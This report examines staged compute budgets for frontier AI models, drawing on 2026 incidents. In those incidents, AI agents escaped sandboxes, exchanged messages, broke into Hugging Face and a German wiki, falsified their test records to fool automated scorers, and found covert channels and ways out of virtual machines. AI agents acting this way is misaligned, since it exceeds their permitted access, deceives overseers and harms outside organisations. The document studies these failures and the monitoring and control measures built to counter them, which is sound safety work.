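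AISI's figures are more useful for estimating a rate because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. In 122 runs with access to the live internet, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 runs. About 8% of runs therefore had at least one such action (95% range roughly 4% to 15%). The affected runs averaged nearly two actions each, possibly because some tasks are more likely to lead to them or because an agent that has broken one rule is more likely to break another. The 8% applies only to AISI's tasks, models and set-up. An agent with no internet connection would have fewer opportunities for such actions, but the agents in July also started without one.

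### Smaller resources or better engineering

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, draws two lessons from the July attack in its statement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training methods may give agents unintended goals, which the agents then pursue by deliberately ignoring safety rules and hiding what they do. A reader who emphasises this second lesson might conclude that agents will always find ways out of sandboxes, so a laboratory should limit the resources inside them. Emphasising the first might instead lead to the conclusion that the laboratory needs better sandboxes and instructions, and that a compute limit would not have helped.

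The speed of the second escape supports the view that sandboxes do not reliably contain AI agents. OpenAI put the repaired service back online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than two days later. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, which engineers could not have repaired in advance. More capable models will probably find more such flaws.

But ordinary mistakes made the attack much easier. OpenAI meant to keep some agents apart, but they shared a service and it had earlier given them a common password for it. Staff also let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. Recorded Future notes that the agents mostly used techniques already known from human attacks. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency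 to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products.

OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for, and describes some of the experiments as preliminary. Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a laboratory runs many copies. Suppose that 5% of agents without the product instructions would attack computer systems, and 0.05% of agents with them. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 1,000 to 10, but it took only one agent to set up the main message board in July.

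Whether a compute limit would have helped depends on what it restricted. Denying the agents a supercomputer would have made little difference, because the attack did not need one. A smaller token allowance would probably have reduced the number of agents involved, but it would also have made the test a poorer measure of the models' full ability. Running fewer agents together would have limited how much they could share. OpenAI could have prevented much of that sharing without reducing compute by giving each agent its own copy of the shared service.

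A limit on each run also fails if agents can use what earlier runs produced. Messages, stolen passwords and working programs stayed in the shared service after the agents that left them stopped running. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator access. They could benefit from reasoning that OpenAI had counted against other agents' limits. The laboratory therefore needs to clear shared storage between runs or treat a series of runs as one run with a combined limit.

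Training can also preserve the results of earlier work, because deleting files does not remove a habit that training has built into a model's weights. The main research model had trained while agents could use an earlier message board, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

The engineering view is better supported for the laboratory's supercomputer, because no agent in the July attack is known to have needed large-scale computing. OpenAI's findings do give the laboratory a reason to start with small token budgets and few copies, even if it also improves the sandbox. According to the UN panel's full brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A small budget would be an additional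 safeguard, but it could not replace safeguards in those areas.

Staged access would have helped only if someone had acted on the warnings. The alert on 27 June and the crash on 4 July were the kind of evidence that should stop a laboratory from moving to the next stage. OpenAI investigated both but resumed testing on 7 July, before the people responsible for incident response understood that agents were exchanging messages or why this mattered.

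### Tampering with the tests

Staged access also depends on reliable test records, and some agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose records it examined showed clear interest in tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained false entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small trials.

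OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two organisations were describing different records or different attempts. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. A laboratory that uses automated scores to decide whether a model gets more compute would still be vulnerable. It could reduce the risk by recording the model's actions from outside the sandbox and having people check a random sample against those records.

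### Incidents that nobody reports

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access but chose the dates the investigation covered. Three investigators spent a total of six days at the company and could not run the main model themselves. The records were often millions of tokens long, and the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR warns that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and that the investigators might not have noticed if it had lied.

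METR did not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* distinguishes METR's brief review from a full investigation of the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's repairs fix the causes or only block this route out of the sandbox.

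Most incident reports also omit the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so readers can't tell whether three break-ins occurred in 300 test runs, which would be alarming, or in 3 million, which would suggest that the safeguards usually work. The July figures allow only a rough estimate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were at most 6% of them. That share is a poor guide to other tests, because it depended on the impossible tasks, the shared service and the agents' influence on one another.

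Published incidents are probably not typical of all incidents. More than a thousand agents exchanging messages and breaking into another company's servers are likely to be noticed, whereas one agent that reads a file it should not may never be. Some incidents also become public late. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), another automatically written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes agents that took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages there. The entry dates from September, well after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

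Researchers could estimate the number of missed incidents by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a company's own monitors find 10 incidents and outside organisations report 5, with 2 appearing on both lists. The monitors caught 2 of the 5 incidents that outsiders reported, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 25, of which 12 are on neither list. This estimate would be too low if both sources mainly notice the same conspicuous cases. Companies would also have to share their lists for researchers to make the estimate. The UN panel notes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

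## How developers and governments stage access now

Developers already give their strongest models access in stages, mostly to the internet, tools and users. In late 2026, public rules and policies contain very little about how much computing power a finished model may use. The closest any company has come to staging compute was a decision about a training run.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's development into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxed environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, other people and organisations can use it too. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

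During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. The model has restricted privileges and runs inside a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a separate computer. Network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Once the model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, live monitoring and controls in the surrounding systems.

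All of these research controls restrict privileges or connections, and none limits tokens or processor hours. In one respect, OpenAI's order is the reverse of what supporters of compute limits want, because the research stage, where OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, includes the training runs that use the largest clusters. OpenAI is relying on isolation to make those runs safe.

OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions must go to either body.

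OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases safeguards on a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute it uses. A model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting this framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

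### Pausing, testing and resuming

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on models it meant to release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the company's largest planned RL run would stay on hold during smaller training runs and evaluations. As with staged access, OpenAI wanted to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked before it scaled up the training compute.

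For inference, OpenAI instead stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The decision depended on what a job could reach, so a very large job with no dangerous tools could continue.

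A decision from the month before shows why short tests are not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that a limited group inside the company had begun to use. It failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, began monitoring whole runs, and then restored limited access.

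OpenAI paused frontier training for 11 days in September after a model escaped its network restrictions, then resumed on 1 October without live internet access. Models now practise on a stored copy of part of the web, which the company calls an "offline world". According to the OpenAI statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), teams of agents searched the research environment for weaknesses during the pause. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a hardware route for secret communication between agents. They found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors.

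These tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. That is hundreds of times as many as Anthropic's model needed for its AES attack. OpenAI has since made high-compute attacks on its own defences part of the safety cases that decide whether training can proceed, so these tests now require a large compute budget. This follows the rule of testing a model with as much compute as it will later be given, but it also means giving the company's best hacking models enormous resources to attack the barriers around them.

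The isolation is incomplete because OpenAI kept some outside connections for measurement, logging and authentication. Its agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, Business Standard reports. METR and Redwood Research then found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would be. Without stated criteria, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI restored access because the evidence improved or because it wanted the access back.

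### A switch for every job

OpenAI was also slow to withdraw access during the September run. A monitor flagged the model's behaviour and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it was supposed to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

OpenAI manages permissions for research jobs with a system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job receives its own ID number. Before the model produces any output for a job, the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. Once someone cancels that permission, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.

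The 12,500 copies in the earlier example would do 31,250 copy-hours of work in two and a half hours, and about 120 in 35 seconds. The switch only helps after someone has noticed a problem, though, and July's agents worked for days before anyone understood what they were doing.

Both accounts describe Control Room as a way to stop suspicious jobs. With small changes, it could also enforce a compute budget by counting the tokens each job uses and refusing further requests once the job reaches its limit. A laboratory with a system like this would already have most of what it needs to grant compute in stages.

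OpenAI published guidelines for these safety cases on 29 September. They recommend storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, and blocking a model's progress if it recognises too often that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, and that OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The laboratory can therefore take ideas from the guidelines when deciding about a finished model, but they don't provide a ready-made standard for that decision.

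### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October. After finding that Claude models had misused real websites, it extended its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations, until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. New detection tools blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tried them, though tools tuned on known cases may do worse on new ones.

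This decision restricts network access but not compute. It also applies only to evaluations, and Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case that happened while a company researcher was using the model for ordinary work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Early versions of both used increases in compute to decide when to test again. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one after every sixfold increase. These triggers don't apply when a company gives an existing model more inference compute. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.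 This is more relevant to the laboratory's problem because a large deployment uses a lot of compute. Up to 2025, neither company's framework capped the compute a finished model could use.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, but judge for themselves how much is enough. They also agree to use methods that avoid underestimating the model's capabilities, such as adjusting the compute it uses at inference. The code would not forbid a developer from testing a model with a few dollars of compute per task and then granting it $100,000 worth, though the developer would have trouble defending the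 tests as adequate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from their own internal use of models, and regularly send the state a summary of their internal-use assessments. Officials can therefore see at least part of a laboratory's decisions about internal use before any public release. At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

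Both laws use the number of operations to determine which models they cover. A laboratory could give a covered model ten thousand times as much inference compute without crossing another numerical threshold. Developers also have considerable freedom over when they assess risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model’s lifecycle", including during development and after deployment. That wording does not require a new assessment when the compute budget increases.

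### Proposals to cap training

Some researchers want governments to be able to impose much stricter limits. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish between restricting training, inference and post-training, which is further training of an existing model. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, governments have to concentrate on restricting inference. They also give preliminary ratings of how ready the tools are. They judge that setting a compute threshold and controlling computing at the level of a whole data centre face no technical hurdles. They give the lowest rating to controls built into chips and software that monitors what chips are doing, which means that these tools don't yet have working prototypes.

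A government has to assume that the owner of a data centre may try to defeat the controls. A laboratory limiting its own model owns the machines and wants the controls to work. It can therefore use software that would be too weak for an international agreement, although the software still has to withstand any attempt by the model to get around it.

*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, builds on an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that undermines the cap. Running existing systems would remain legal. The cap applies to training because it is easier to detect than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run, and nobody can yet prove to a rival state that every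 copy of a trained model has been deleted.

For a laboratory that has already built its model, the monitored data centres might matter more than the cap. *The Closing Window* suggests that a model that needs a great deal of inference compute to become dangerous may be dangerous only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That protection would disappear if better software let the same model become just as dangerous on a small cluster.

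### An illustrative ladder

The following ladder is an illustration, not any company's policy. It starts at about $10 per task, the cost of the laboratory's original tests, and rises in four tenfold steps to $100,000. Each budget covers everything spent on one project, including tokens, repeated attempts, other copies of the model and programs run on the cluster. The requirements accumulate, so a model with a $10,000 budget must also meet those for $100 and $1,000.

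| Budget per project | Tests to pass at that budget | Monitoring | Who decides | What causes withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Hacking and escape tests in a closed container | Automated checks of every action, with records kept outside the sandbox | A safety reviewer from outside the project | An attempt to leave the sandbox or alter records |
| $1,000 | Tests of many copies running together | A job pauses if nobody can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes | The laboratory's safety team | Unapproved contact between copies, or unexplained compute use |
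| $10,000 | Attacks on the sandbox by the laboratory's best hacking model | Staff plant fake violations to see whether the monitors catch them | A committee that can overrule the research director | A missed fake violation, or results well above the forecast |
| $100,000 | Repeat tests by outside evaluators, and a full safety case | A person always on duty who can stop every job | The board, after reading the outside evaluators' report | A change to the model or its tools, until someone repeats the tests |

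OpenAI already uses a 30-minute rule like the one in the second row. According to Help Net Security, its teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within that time that a serious alert is false. In the table, "withdrawal" means returning the model to the last budget at which it had a clean record while reviewers look for the cause. Staff are more likely to use this penalty than a complete shutdown because it is milder.

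The forecast in the third row comes from the model's results at the smaller budgets. If the model solves far more tasks than forecast, the laboratory no longer understands how its ability grows with compute and has no basis for the next step.

Testing costs more at each level. If the laboratory makes 300 test runs at the first level for $100 each and sees no serious violation, it has spent $30,000 and can be 95% confident that the rate of serious violations is below about 1% per run. The same assurance costs $300,000 at the second level, $3 million at the third and $30 million at the fourth. With only 30 runs at the fourth level, the cost falls to $3 million, but the laboratory can rule out only rates above about 10%. The evidence therefore tends to be weakest at the largest budget, where one violation could do the most harm. Outside evaluation and constant supervision at that level partly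 compensate for this.

#### Training jobs

Training jobs that a model submits itself need a separate approval step because a job's cost is a poor guide to its importance. For a few hundred dollars, a model might retrain a small copy of an existing system and remove its safety training.

Under this gate, the tested model may write the training program, but a person has to read it and submit it. The job gets its own limit on training compute, and the model it produces starts with a $100 budget, even if the model that wrote the program had reached a higher one. A research manager and a safety reviewer both have to approve the job, and a monitor compares what the job does with what the program was supposed to do. The laboratory withdraws the permission if the tested model starts a training run any other way, for instance by disguising it as a simulation.

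This would stop short of letting AI systems improve themselves without people. OpenAI accepts a similar limit in principle. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

#### Quantum processors

A dollar limit is also unsuitable for a quantum processor, because an upgrade can change what the same fee buys. The permission instead covers circuits up to a maximum size on one named machine.

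The model must first pass the sandbox test with simulated quantum services, and after that it can reach the supplier only through a relay. The safety committee decides whether to grant access, with advice from a quantum specialist and a cryptographer. The committee withdraws access if a circuit does not match its stated purpose or if the model tries to contact the supplier directly.

### How the ladder can fail

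Users can exceed a budget without intending to. If 12 teams each have a $10,000 project on the same problem, the model can spend $120,000 on it, which is more than the highest level allows. A system like Control Room would show 12 legitimate jobs. The laboratory can add up spending by problem instead of by account, but someone then has to judge whether two projects are the same, and a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to describe its project as new.

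A fixed spending cap also becomes less restrictive as software improves. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If inference became three times as efficient each year, $1,000 would buy as much after two years as $9,000 does today, so a model could gain almost a full level without anyone approving it. If it became 60 times as efficient each year, the model would gain a level in about seven months. Inference may not improve at the same rate as training, and falling chip prices would add to the effect. To keep the levels meaningful, the laboratory has to lower the dollar amounts regularly or repeat the tests whenever the agent software improves.

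Competition can weaken staged limits on computing access more quickly than technology does. Suppose a rival announces a drug that its model designed with a $50,000 computing budget, while the laboratory's own model is still limited to $10,000. The research director can argue that the remaining tests are a formality, or that one project deserves an exception. After several exceptions, ignoring the limit becomes normal practice. A company that writes its own policy can also change it when it starts to put the company at a disadvantage. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached the framework's thresholds, although it says the new safeguards are tougher. Setting written criteria before the test results arrive makes such changes easier to notice but can't prevent them.

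Reviewers may also depend on the developer they are reviewing. If four independent reviews each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all four will miss it in about 0.16% of cases. If all four rely on the same incomplete records from the developer, the chance could be as high as 20%, no better than a single review. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities after OpenAI's own extensive testing, which is a good argument for outside reviewers. Such reviewers are most useful when they choose what to examine, have their own access to the model and can publish a negative conclusion without the developer's approval.

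### Delay, lost research and rivals

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that many jobs had to wait for upgraded environments. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. A laboratory with the same overhead and a fixed number of processors would get about 17% less work done.

Complete physical isolation would take more resources. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that disconnecting data centres entirely would require stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the added security would be worth it. Cutting off the internet also limits what developers can learn about a model. Anthropic discontinued some evaluations when it did so, and testers cannot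 use a stored copy of the web to see how a model treats a live site that changes in response to it.

Some of the loss is to safety research, which uses the same clusters. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work into the upgraded environments first. A laboratory using the ladder could also reduce it by starting its tests with the compute budgets that its safety projects need.

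If each level takes three weeks of tests and one week of review, the model reaches the top budget of $100,000 after 16 weeks. Projects that need only $100 wait four weeks, so the longest delay affects only the most expensive work. This delays much less work than halting everything until all the tests are complete. But if the laboratory produces a new model every four months and starts each one at the bottom level, its newest model has the top budget for only a few days before it is replaced. That would put strong pressure on the laboratory to carry test results over from one model to the next. Doing so is reasonable for small updates but risky for large ones, because a new model can behave differently from its predecessor even when most scores are similar.

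Rivals that do not wait can use those 16 weeks to win customers, publish discoveries or train a successor. A laboratory that waits loses little on tasks where scores level off early as compute increases, but it loses a lot in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where more compute keeps helping. These fields include the abilities that most need testing, so competitive pressure to rush is likely to be strongest for the most dangerous abilities.

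OpenAI argues that international standards would help solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today. *The Closing Window* goes further, arguing that almost any sustained restraint requires states to verify one another's compliance. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust. Inspecting a compute ladder would be harder than counting missiles. Inspectors can count the processors in a data centre, but they would need the developer's internal records to learn whether those processors gave a thousand users one answer each or gave a single untested model a thousand times its approved compute budget.
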